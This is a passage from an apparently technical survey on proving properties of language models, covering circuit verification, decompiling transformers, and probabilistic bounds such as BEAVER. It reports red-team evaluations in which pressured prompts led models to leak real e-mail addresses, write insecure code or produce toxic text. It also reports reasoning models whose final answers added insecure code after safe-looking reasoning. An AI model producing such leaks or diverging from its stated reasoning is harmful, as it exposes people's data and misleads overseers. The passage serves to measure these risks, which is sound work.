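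Errors in the code are a risk too. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* applied a linear programme to GPT-2 and reported tokens that could never win. Its author then noticed a missing bias term and revised the list, but according to a later notice, another bug changes the conclusions. Some of the results also depended on differences of around 10⁻⁷, where rounding errors matter. One can check the solver's results without trusting it. If it finds a winning *h*, one can multiply *h* by the output matrix and look at the logits. If it excludes a token in a model without a bias, one can check the weights $a_k$ in exact arithmetic.

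Later theory suggests that little more can be proved from the last layer alone. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that an output layer with only two input coordinates can, in principle, make the correct token the top choice and give it almost exactly the right probability. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. A narrow output layer does exclude many complete rankings of the vocabulary (with four tokens and two coordinates, only 12 of the 24 possible orders can occur), but a safety claim rarely depends on the complete ranking.

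A developer can even guarantee that the last layer excludes no token by scaling all the weight vectors to the same length, as Grivas notes. If the vectors point in different directions and there is no bias, token X gets the highest score when *h* equals $w_X$, because the dot product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way. Whether any prompt produces that *h* still depends on the layers below.

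### How many replies are possible

A counting argument also limits how many different replies a model can give, again for any vocabulary and depth. A model that always outputs its most likely next token gives one reply to each prompt, so it can't have more replies than prompts. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 50,257¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 50,257¹¹ possible replies of eleven. At least 99.998% of those replies therefore can't be produced by any ten-token prompt.

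Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extended this argument to prompts made of *m* arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. If each of a vector's *d* coordinates lies between −*r* and *r*, and the model can't distinguish differences smaller than ε, the number of replies is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

The length at which some replies become unreachable is therefore at most proportional to *m*. Beyond this limit, the bound on the share of reachable replies shrinks by a factor of *v* with each further token. An unreachable reply also has a probability of at most 50% under plain sampling. If its probability were higher, each of its tokens would have a probability above 50% given the tokens before it and would be the top choice, so the reply would be reachable.

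The researchers tested this on several families of open models by searching for one to five vectors that would make a model reproduce a given text exactly. The search usually succeeded up to a certain text length and then failed abruptly. That length grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The predicted limit was 8 to 20 times the observed one, or 5 to 11 times with a more detailed description of the vectors the models use. These predictions rely on ranges measured on 10,000 random prompts, so they are estimates, not proved limits.

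The count has little use for safety because it doesn't show which replies are unreachable. Ordinary text was easier to reach than random tokens, so most of the unreachable replies are probably gibberish.

### Making the problem smaller

Since the last layer excludes so little, a useful proof has to work through the rest of the model, and it is easier if it compares only a few candidate outputs. Proving that "Paris" is the top choice requires bounding its margin over 50,256 rivals. Comparing it with "London" alone requires bounding one margin, which depends on *h* only through its dot product with the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. That doesn't rule out a third token beating both, unless the sampling code removes all the other tokens. A proof can also skip any rival whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, because a token that beats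 all the others beats that one too, but this wouldn't reduce the number of comparisons in the language models that Grivas and colleagues tested.

Another option is to keep the full vocabulary but group similar tokens, as the sub-cubic proofs do with small numbers. Sorting 50,257 tokens into 500 groups reduces the number of three-token combinations by a factor of about a million. Any method can be used to choose the groups, even an unreliable one, because the proof only has to check how much the table entries vary within each group.

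That variation makes the bound looser. If every attention score is within δ of its group's typical score, the attention weights can be off by a factor of up to $e^{2\delta}$. This factor is about 1.2 when δ is 0.1 and about 7.4 when δ is 1. Some error is unavoidable, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors. Tokens with irregular surroundings may need a group of their own.

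Grouping the outputs is easier and can make the specification more sensible. If "Paris" is acceptable with or without a leading space, the proof only has to show that at least one of the two tokens scores higher than every unacceptable token.

The third option is to restrict the inputs, for example by fixing most of the prompt and leaving a few positions free, as Stambler and colleagues do. If only one position is free, a computer can try all 50,257 tokens. At a millisecond per run, this takes 50 seconds. Two free positions take 29 days and three take 4,000 years. Limiting what can go in each position helps more than any clever bound. A template with three blanks and a list of 100 names for each has a million versions, which the computer can check in 17 minutes. Apart from rounding error, the result is exact for a model of any depth, but it doesn't cover reworded templates or names that aren't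 on the list.

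## Verifying one task inside a larger model

Restricting the prompt and comparing only two candidate tokens makes a proof shorter, but the proof still has to account for every attention head and neuron, including many that may contribute little to the task. Interpretability researchers therefore look for a circuit, a part of the model that can do one task on its own. A proof can then cover only the circuit.

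In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to verify individual tasks inside a model the size of GPT-2 small. One task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The model can be drawn as a graph, with a connection wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit keeps some of these connections and replaces whatever the others carry with zero. The remaining components keep their trained weights.

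### Four properties of a circuit

Somani compares only the logits of a few candidate tokens, such as the two quotation marks. In the table, *C*(*x*) is the candidate the circuit gives the highest logit on prompt *x*, *P*(*x*) is a short reference program's answer, and *D* is a fixed list of prompts.

| Property | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | $C(x)=P(x)$ for all $x\in D$ | The circuit always picks the mark that opened the quotation. |
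| Invariance | $C(x)=C(x')$ for all $x,x'\in D$ that differ only in irrelevant ways | The words inside the quotation make no difference. |
| Necessity | For every connection *e*, deleting *e* changes $C(x)$ for some $x\in D$ | Without the connection from the head to the logits, the circuit gets some prompts wrong. |
| Robustness | For all $x\in D$, $C(x)$ stays the same if each coordinate of the final vector moves by up to ε | Small changes to the final vector never turn a double quote into a single one. |

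Invariance follows from agreement if the program itself ignores the irrelevant differences. Necessity applies only to the circuit. The full model may have another way to do the task, and if so, it could lose a connection the circuit needs without making a mistake.

Robustness has an exact formula. Let *y* be the circuit's choice, *t* another candidate, and *m* the margin of *y* over *t*. If $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the two tokens' weight vectors, adding a small vector η to the final vector changes the margin by $(u_y-u_t)\cdot\eta$. The most harmful η moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so the margin falls by

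$$\varepsilon\sum_i |u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}|$$

The choice is safe exactly when *m* is larger than this. The largest safe change, or radius, is therefore

$$\rho(x)=\min_{t\ne y}\frac{m}{\sum_i |u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}|}$$

For example, if the two weight vectors differ by (2, −1) and the margin is 0.6, the radius is 0.2. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 reduces the margin by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which brings it to zero.

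This radius is tight, unlike the radii from linear relaxation, because only a linear step separates the final vector from the logits. This holds only if the model doesn't normalise the final vector. The radius doesn't measure how far editing the prompt moves the final vector.

### A model with 8,000 parameters

Somani started with a transformer that has about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary. The model learned to close quotations and to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has only 128 possible inputs. The quotation circuit has three connections and the bracket circuit has six.

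To prove a property, Somani translated the circuit into formulas and gave them to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. For agreement, the conditions describe an input on which the circuit and the reference program give different answers. The solver either proves agreement by showing that no such input exists or returns one as a counterexample. Both circuits passed all four tests, with ε set to 0.01. Agreement could also have been checked by running the circuits on all 128 inputs, but robustness covers infinitely many changes to the final vector, which can't be tested one by one.

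Ordinary transformer parts are hard to express in such formulas, so Somani had replaced several of them. In place of softmax, the model used sparsemax, a piecewise linear function that can give tokens exactly zero attention. The neurons used a version of ReLU, and a new piecewise linear normalisation avoided dividing by a standard deviation.

This normalisation caused a problem when Somani retrained the model. The verifier could handle only changes to the final vector that kept it within one linear piece. On each task, 64 of the 128 inputs were too close to the edge of a piece, even at ε = 0.001, so the result was "unknown", although no answer was wrong. A model trained without normalisation passed at every ε tested.

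Attention scores were still difficult to handle because they are products of uncertain numbers. Somani replaced the scores in some heads with short programs that choose where to attend from the tokens' identities and positions. This reduced the solver's conditions from about 66,000 per connection to 31,000. But when Somani retrained the model to recover its accuracy, it learned to do the task without the programs. Penalising this made another head take over, and Somani had to replace that head too.

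### Searching for a circuit at GPT-2 scale

For the larger experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax and the ReLU variant, then removed all 25 of its normalisation steps during 5,000 further training steps. Its average loss on web text (lower is better) rose only slightly, from 3.197 to 3.206. An ordinary model trained the same way had a loss of 3.134.

Somani then searched this model for small circuits and tested each one on prompts not used in the search. After every round, Somani added the test prompts to the search set and switched to a new test set.

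| Prompts used in the search | New test prompts | Quotation circuit, correct | Bracket circuit, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quotation circuit had 17 connections and failed on one prompt, which is enough to disprove the claim of agreement on every prompt. The bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had grown to 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

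Both tasks amount to finding the opening character and copying its type, so the difference in circuit size probably reflects how this model distributes the work rather than how hard the tasks are. There is also no known correct circuit to compare these against. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, note that researchers have no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. They test their search methods on artificial models built around a known circuit.

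### Building a circuit that can be verified

Somani then dropped the bracket task and stopped trying to cover unseen prompts, aiming instead for a quotation circuit that is correct on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts from the previous round. Half of them use single quotes and half use double quotes.

The circuit found by the search contained two attention heads, and Somani replaced the attention scores of both with programs. After the whole model was retrained, it eventually answered every prompt correctly. Deleting both programs changed none of those answers, because the model already had another way to do the task. Before the replacement, it was still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the two original heads deleted.

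The next attempt froze every other parameter and trained only the value and output matrices of the two program heads. These matrices affect the model only through their own heads. If someone deletes the heads, the effect of the training disappears completely, so the training cannot have created a new way around the programs. The full model and the circuit on its own now both gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts. A last search removed one of the two heads, leaving three connections:

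$$\text{embedding}\;\to\;\text{first MLP layer}\;\to\;\text{program head}\;\to\;\text{logits}$$

This circuit is easy to check because, for any given prompt, the program head attends to known positions and there is no normalisation. The only nonlinear part is the MLP layer, where the verifier finds the sign of each neuron's input using exact fractions, so the calculation gives exact logits. It took 67 seconds for all 1,280 prompts. An earlier version of the verifier, which wrote the whole circuit out as solver conditions, took 494 seconds to set up a single prompt and would have needed about a week for all of them.

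The circuit passed all four tests. Deleting any one of the three connections made it wrong on all 640 prompts with one of the two kinds of quotation mark. The robustness radius was between 0.015 and 0.036. The smallest radius is about a twentieth of the standard deviation of coordinates near the full model's output, which is about 0.3.

### What the proof leaves out

The verified circuit belongs to a modified model that uses sparsemax, has no normalisation, and replaces a trained attention pattern with a program. Somani does not claim that the original head follows the same rule, or that the original model contains a circuit with three connections.

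The proof also compares only two tokens. It shows that the double quote has a higher logit than the single quote where it should, but any of the other 50,255 tokens could have a higher logit than both.

The proof covers only the 1,280 prompts on the list, and the solver found an artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on the listed prompts is enough to show that it agrees with the program on them. The proof adds exact arithmetic and the guarantee about small changes to the final vector.

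The backup route limits what the proof implies about the full model. The model still gives 1,256 correct answers with the program heads deleted, so it mostly doesn't need them. The four properties describe the circuit with everything else set to zero, but in normal use the rest of the model also contributes to the logits. The only evidence that the full model answers correctly comes from running it on the same 1,280 prompts.

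One can avoid changing the model by proving something about a substitute. Somani also trained small ReLU networks to imitate two existing circuits and used the solver to check whether a simple program matched each network. For brackets, the program matched the network on every input in a limited domain. For quotations, the program had matched all the examples used to find it, but the solver found a short string on which the program gave the wrong mark. A proof about an imitation applies to the original circuit only if the two match exactly on the same domain.

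### Matching the model over a region of inputs

Somani's circuits have to agree with a program on a list of prompts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead required circuits to stay close to the original model throughout a continuous region of inputs. They worked with small image models. Such a region makes more sense for images than for text, because an image with a slightly darker pixel is still a valid input.

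Their method combines the model and a copy of the circuit into one network that gives both the same image. A standard verifier, which combines linear relaxation with splitting the problem into cases, then bounds the difference between the two outputs. The search starts with the full model and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the difference stays within a set tolerance for every image in the region.

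The table compares these circuits with those found by the usual kind of search, which checks the difference on only a few sample images. Sizes and times are averages.

| Images | Components in the model | Size, usual search | Share of those that hold over the region | Size, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 min |
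| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Airport runways | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the proved circuits hold over the region, because the search accepts only circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than the circuits the usual search finds, but the usual search is faster, taking less than a second. The guarantee is fairly weak. For digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and the circuit's logit for the correct digit had to be within 2 of the model's, so the circuit and the model could still choose different digits.

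Larger regions required larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average digit circuit grew from 16 of the 31 neurons to 29. As with Somani's bracket circuit, meeting the stricter requirement took most of the model. Some of the extra neurons may remain only because the verifier ran out of time to prove them unnecessary.

Setting the removed components' outputs to zero is also somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also searched for circuits that tolerate any values those outputs could take over a region of inputs. Circuits found using zeros or average values passed this test only 33% to 63% of the time.

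The same work explains why a necessity test like Somani's doesn't prove that a circuit is as small as possible. In a simplified version of its example, a circuit adds up three components with outputs *a*, *b* and −*b*. Deleting any one of them changes the total, so each appears necessary. But deleting both *b* and −*b* leaves *a*, which is the right answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit from their search has no such removable group if adding components never makes a good circuit bad, and they give conditions under which that holds.

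Under the same conditions, it is also possible to prove a minimum circuit size. If deleting a set of components from the full model makes it fail, every valid circuit must contain at least one component from that set. If two such sets share no components, every valid circuit has at least two components. In some runs on the digit model, this minimum equalled the size of the circuit already found, which proved that no smaller valid circuit exists.

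None of these models was a transformer. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about the search for a circuit in GPT-2 small. Such searches often give a different circuit when a few of the examples change. The method repeats the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps the components that appear in nearly all the results. Suppose each subset leaves out each example independently with probability 90%, and five examples change. A subset contains none of the five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the search on it gives the same result as before. The change can therefore affect at most 41% of the results, and a component that appeared in more than 91% of them will still appear in more than half.

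The circuits for GPT-2 small had up to 80% fewer connections than those from the ordinary search and were at least as accurate. But the guarantee covers only which components belong to the circuit, not what the circuit will output. It holds with a chosen level of confidence, because the method estimates the percentages from a sample of subsets.

### Proofs about programs, for every length

A program can be easier to verify than a network, even on inputs of unlimited length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting and designed to express what transformers can learn to do on inputs of any length. A C-RASP program for checking brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts a string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals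 are equal at the end.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control software in which every variable updates once per step. A count becomes a running total that depends only on its previous value and the current symbol. An existing tool can then prove that two programs accept the same strings, whatever their length, or return a string that only one of them accepts.

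The researchers also searched for programs automatically, making small random changes and favouring programs that classified more example strings correctly. For the bracket task, this produced a program that was right on 99.5% of new strings. They then gave the search a correct reference program and, each time the proof failed, added a counterexample to the example strings. After 21 rounds and about 70 seconds of computing, they had a compact program that was provably correct on all strings.

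This succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks within the time limit. In a second experiment, the reference program was only a partial specification. The search had to find a new program that fit a set of examples and never accepted a string the specification forbids, and it did so for 11 of the 18 tasks. No method can succeed on every program, because the general problem is undecidable even for C-RASP.

However, these programs don't come from a trained transformer, so a proof that a program checks brackets correctly implies nothing about a transformer that learned the same task from the same examples.

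Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from the transformer instead. They prove that a GPT-2-style model with linear normalisation has an exact translation into a related language. The translation creates a separate variable for every route through the model, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by about one more than its number of heads. A model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, would need about 5 × 10¹³ variables.

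Huang and colleagues therefore delete most of the program and replace what is left with simple operations where they can. They accept the result if it makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of test inputs. This often produced a short, readable program, such as one that counts brackets, for small models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but not for models that failed on longer inputs. A proof about one of these short programs would apply to the transformer only on inputs where the two agree, and a 90% match on a sample doesn't show which inputs those are.

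### Turning attention into an automaton

A weighted automaton is another simple model with well-developed proof methods. It has a fixed number of states and one matrix of weights for each token. To process a text, it multiplies a vector by the matrices of the tokens in order, then turns the result into a number. Standard algorithms can decide whether two weighted automata give the same number for every text.

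Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, describe a way to convert a one-layer transformer into one. Their starting point is that a computer can calculate attention one token at a time. If $s_i$ is the attention score of token *i* and $v_i$ is its value vector, two running totals are enough:

$$N_i=N_{i-1}+e^{s_i}v_i,\qquad Z_i=Z_{i-1}+e^{s_i}$$

The output is $N_n/Z_n$. The published version stores a running average and then divides by the total again, so removing the second division corrects it. The scores also depend on the last token, so the calculation must either be given that token in advance or keep separate totals for each possible last token.

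The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the combined text. The table has rank *r* if it is a sum of *r* simple patterns like those in the Max-of-4 models' QK tables. By a classical theorem, an automaton with *r* states can then reproduce the outputs exactly.

Attention doesn't generally satisfy this condition, even in very simple cases. For example, suppose a head attends equally to all tokens and outputs the fraction that are A. If a text begins with one A and *i* Bs and ends with *j* more Bs, the output is 1/(1 + *i* + *j*). The table of these fractions is the Hilbert matrix, whose rank keeps growing with its size, so no finite automaton can match this head on texts of every length.

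Agarwal and colleagues limit the length of the beginnings and endings, keep only the largest patterns in the table, and bound the error from this approximation. But the table grows exponentially with the length limit. It has about four million entries for two symbols and a limit of 10, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for GPT-2's vocabulary and a limit of only two tokens.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's random outputs follow roughly the same distribution as a given automaton. The test needs only samples from the model, so it could apply to a model whose weights are secret. The number of samples again grows exponentially with text length. The stated guarantee is also too strong, because no test with a limited number of samples can reach the right verdict with high probability however close the difference between the distributions is to the threshold. Because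 their approach requires so much computation, they have not yet tried it on a real transformer.

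## Bounding the replies to a fixed prompt

Somani's circuit proof covers 1,280 prompts, but only for a small part of a modified model. Fixing the prompt completely makes it possible to prove something about a full-size language model exactly as its developer released it. No part of the input is uncertain any more, so a proof doesn't have to bound anything inside the network. A single run of the model on a text, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole reply $y_1\dots y_n$ to the prompt *x*:

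$$\mu(y_1\dots y_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(y_i\mid x,\,y_1\dots y_{i-1})$$

Once the prompt is fixed, the only uncertainty is which reply the model will sample. There are too many possible replies to list, but a small number of them often account for much of the probability. A verifier can therefore check replies one by one, starting with the most likely, and treat the rest as unknown. Because softmax gives every token a positive probability, the verifier can't prove that the model never breaks a rule, but it can put an upper bound on the probability that the model does.

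### A tree of partial replies

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm that bounds *P*, the probability that a checker will accept the model's reply. The checker must be a program that always gives the same verdict on the same reply.

BEAVER builds a tree that starts from the empty reply and branches at each new token, so every point in the tree is a partial or finished reply with a known probability. At each step, the algorithm picks the most probable reply that it hasn't yet dealt with. If the reply is finished, the checker judges it. If it is only partial, one forward pass adds a branch for each possible next token. Let *A* be the total probability of the accepted replies so far, and *R* that of the rejected ones. Then

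$$A\;\le\;P\;\le\;1-R$$

The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unresolved replies. The bounds are sound after every step because they allow for both extremes, in which those replies are all acceptable or all break the rule. A user can therefore stop at any time.

Suppose the prompt asks who wrote a confidential memo, and the reply must not contain the name "Smith". The probabilities here are invented.

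| Step | Partial reply the model continues | What the forward pass adds | Lower bound on *P* | Upper bound on *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "Sorry" 0.60, "Dr" 0.30, all other tokens 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | reply ends 0.54, reply continues 0.06 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3 | "Dr" | "Dr Smith" 0.24, other continuations 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

In step 2, the model ends its reply after "Sorry" with probability 0.9, so the finished reply "Sorry" has probability 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54. This reply doesn't contain the name, so the lower bound rises to 0.54. In step 3, "Smith" follows "Dr" with probability 0.8. Nothing the model writes afterwards can remove the name, so the algorithm rejects "Dr Smith" and all its continuations at once. After three forward passes, the algorithm has proved that the model names Smith in 24% to 46% of its replies.

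The algorithm stops when every unresolved reply has a probability below a chosen tolerance, such as 0.001. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploring the tree reaches the tolerance in fewer forward passes. A partial reply is never more probable than its own beginning, so an algorithm that always expands the most probable partial reply will expand all those above the tolerance before any below it. Every other method has to expand those same replies. Fewer than 1,000 partial replies of any given length can have a probability above 0.001, since their probabilities add up to at most 1, so 32,000 forward passes are always enough for replies of up to 32 tokens.

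Adding a branch for every token would be impractical with a vocabulary of 150,000, so BEAVER keeps no more than the 500 most likely next tokens and counts the others as permanently unresolved. The bounds remain sound but are about two percentage points looser on the longer tasks.

### Results for five models

The November 2026 version of the study covers five instruction-following models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and publicly available weights. It uses three tasks with 300 prompts each. Every prompt combines a test request with instructions that press the model to comply. In the privacy task, a reply breaks the rule if it contains one of 3,294 real e-mail addresses from the archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company. In the code task, a reply breaks the rule if its code matches a known insecure pattern. In the toxicity task, it does so if an automatic classifier gives any part of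 it a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Replies can be up to 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

A prompt is "risky" if the model provably breaks the rule more than 10% of the time, "safe" if it provably breaks it at most 10% of the time, and "open" if neither has been proved. Each cell gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
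|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another. Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky prompts for toxicity and Gemma-3-12B has the most, but the two are close on code. All the prompts push the model toward bad outputs, so the counts don't describe ordinary use.

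"Safe" is a weak label here, because a prompt can receive it even if the model leaks an address in 9% of its replies. It is still harder to prove than "risky". The algorithm can certify a prompt as risky once it finds rule-breaking replies with a total probability above 10%, and one bad opening may be enough. To certify the prompt as safe, it has to find acceptable finished replies that make up at least 90% of the probability. A model can refuse a request in hundreds of ways, each with a small probability, so the algorithm can leave a prompt undecided even when the model nearly always refuses it.

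Lowering the tolerance leaves fewer prompts open, but each tenfold reduction takes five to seven times as many forward passes. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99, and most of the newly resolved ones were safe. The average number of forward passes rose from 219 to 6,126.

At the study's usual tolerance of 0.001, a prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks, with 32 prompts running at once on one or two graphics processors. A prompt in the privacy task, where replies are shorter, took 3.5 seconds. In the toxicity task, the classifier used more time than the language model because it checks every partial reply.

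Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws whole replies at random. That verifier adds the exact probability of each new reply to the accepted or rejected total, so its bounds are also sound. On privacy, the two methods sorted the prompts almost identically, but random drawing took 13 times as many forward passes because it kept producing the same few addresses. On code, BEAVER certified 20% more prompts as risky with two thirds of the forward passes. On toxicity, it certified 7.6 times as many with less than a quarter of the passes, probably in part because it can reject a toxic opening together with all its continuations, while the random verifier counts one reply at a time.

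### What the bound covers

The guarantee holds for one set of weights and one prompt, and a reworded prompt needs a new proof. It also depends on the checker, which may classify a reply differently than a person would. A reply that reaches the 32-token limit counts as finished, so it passes if those tokens are acceptable, even if the next sentence would break the rule.

The main results also assume a temperature of 1. The model's logits are divided by the temperature before softmax, so values below 1 make likely tokens more likely. Many deployed models run at a lower temperature and exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the code task for Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.7, with sampling limited to the most likely tokens. The number of open prompts fell from 144 to 9 and the number of safe ones rose from 53 to 189, while the number of risky ones hardly changed.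 When the model always outputs its top choice, no prompt stays open, because there is only one reply to check.

The proof also assumes the computed probabilities are exact. In practice they vary slightly from run to run, and two runs with the same settings put 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts in different categories. The bounds would need a small allowance for rounding, like the one Gross and colleagues left for later work.

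Reply length is the main obstacle to extending the method. Suppose a model gives its top choice a probability of 90% at every step. Its most likely reply then has a probability of 19% at 16 tokens, 3% at 32 tokens and about 10⁻²³ at 500 tokens. After 66 tokens, even the most likely reply falls below a tolerance of 0.001. If all of this model's replies were longer than that and none broke the rule early, BEAVER would stop with the trivial bounds of 0 and 1. It could still prove that a model often breaks a rule within the first few words.

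### Answers that depart from their reasoning

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before a short answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled such chains, treated each one as part of the prompt, and bounded only the answer. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, with 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task. They wanted to know how often safe-looking reasoning precedes an answer that BEAVER certifies as risky.

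On toxicity, this was rare, happening after 6 of the 103 chains in which the DeepSeek model decided to refuse and 9 of the 301 such chains from the Qwen model. On code, it happened after 11 of the 49 DeepSeek chains whose draft code passed the checker and 80 of the 164 such chains from Qwen.

In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft in the chain of thought stopped just before the insecure line, which the answer then added. The draft passed because it was incomplete, so these code results don't show that the models reason one way and act another. Still, someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have missed the problem.

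The bound also applies only to the chain of thought that was sampled. For 9 of the 10 code prompts, the DeepSeek model's answer was certified risky after some chains and safe after others.

### A bound from one side

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches the same kind of tree but looks only for harmful replies. The method adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a sound lower bound however much of the tree remains unexplored.

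The search can therefore use unreliable hints. The hint here is a "harmful direction", the difference between the average of the model's internal vectors over 64 harmful replies and the average over 64 harmless ones. The search expands partial replies that are fairly probable and whose internal vectors point in that direction. If the hint is wrong, the search finds less harm and the bound is lower but still sound.

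The method can detect replies that are far too rare for sampling to find. In one test on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling found no harmful replies and could only place their probability between 0 and 26%, with 95% confidence. At a temperature of 0.4, the search proved a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻³⁴. This bound adds little, since softmax already gives every reply a nonzero probability. The largest bound, for Llama-3.2-3B on another request, was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or at least one harmful reply in every 750,000 on average. That could matter for a prompt that people send very often.

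This method can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of it on 50 prompts per task with two models, using roughly the same budget as for BEAVER. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in every case. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, for example, it certified 20 and BEAVER certified 47. The comparison favours BEAVER because a threshold of 10% doesn't reward finding very rare replies.

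### Guarantees from random samples

A more familiar kind of guarantee uses independent random samples and accepts a small chance of being wrong. If a model fails with probability *q*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* samples is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives

$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of the sampled replies fail, the failure rate is at most *q* with 95% confidence. For 3,000 samples, *q* is about 0.1%, as in the earlier Max-of-4 example. The 1934 Clopper–Pearson interval extends this calculation to cases where some of the sampled replies fail.

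Such a statistical certificate doesn't require access to the model's weights or probabilities, and it works for replies of any length. It can also take less computation than BEAVER. If 29 random replies to a prompt all follow the rule, the failure rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. At 32 tokens each, those replies take 928 forward passes, while BEAVER used 1,139 per prompt on the code task and still left many prompts unresolved. The random verifier in the BEAVER study needed many more passes because its bounds also had to hold with certainty.

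Bounding the rate of rare failures takes far more samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that bounding the failure rate at 1 in 100,000 requires almost 300,000 trials without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used test, has only 520 prompts, so a perfect result bounds the failure rate at 0.57%.

Testing each prompt once also misses failures that appear only when the prompt is repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

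Angell and colleagues can use fewer samples by drawing them from an altered model that produces harmful replies more often. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimate is correct on average, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But the estimate is not a bound, and it can be too low if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original does.

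Some statistical certificates already exist for language models. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested image-reading models on simulated driving scenes, with 200 random scenes per certificate. Qwen2-VL-7B had to recognise that a right turn was possible. With 95% confidence, it does so 78% to 88% of the time in clear weather but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

Drawing prompts at random and running BEAVER on each combines the two kinds of guarantee. Llama-3.3-70B was provably risky on 155 of the 300 code prompts, so with 95% confidence it is risky on at least 46% of the prompts in the distribution they came from. The upper limit of 57% applies only to the share of prompts that BEAVER can certify as risky, because some of the prompts it left undecided may be risky too. Chaudhary and colleagues used the same combination and found that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing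 private e-mail information on their distribution of adversarial prompts.

A certificate can also cover a model together with its safety filter. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a second model to check each part of a reply as it appears, and regenerates any part that the second model flags. The paper uses a set of test prompts to bound the average risk. If the test finds no risk, one of the paper's two formulas reduces to the calculation for zero failures. The second model also scores the risk, so the certificate doesn't cover harm that this model fails to recognise.

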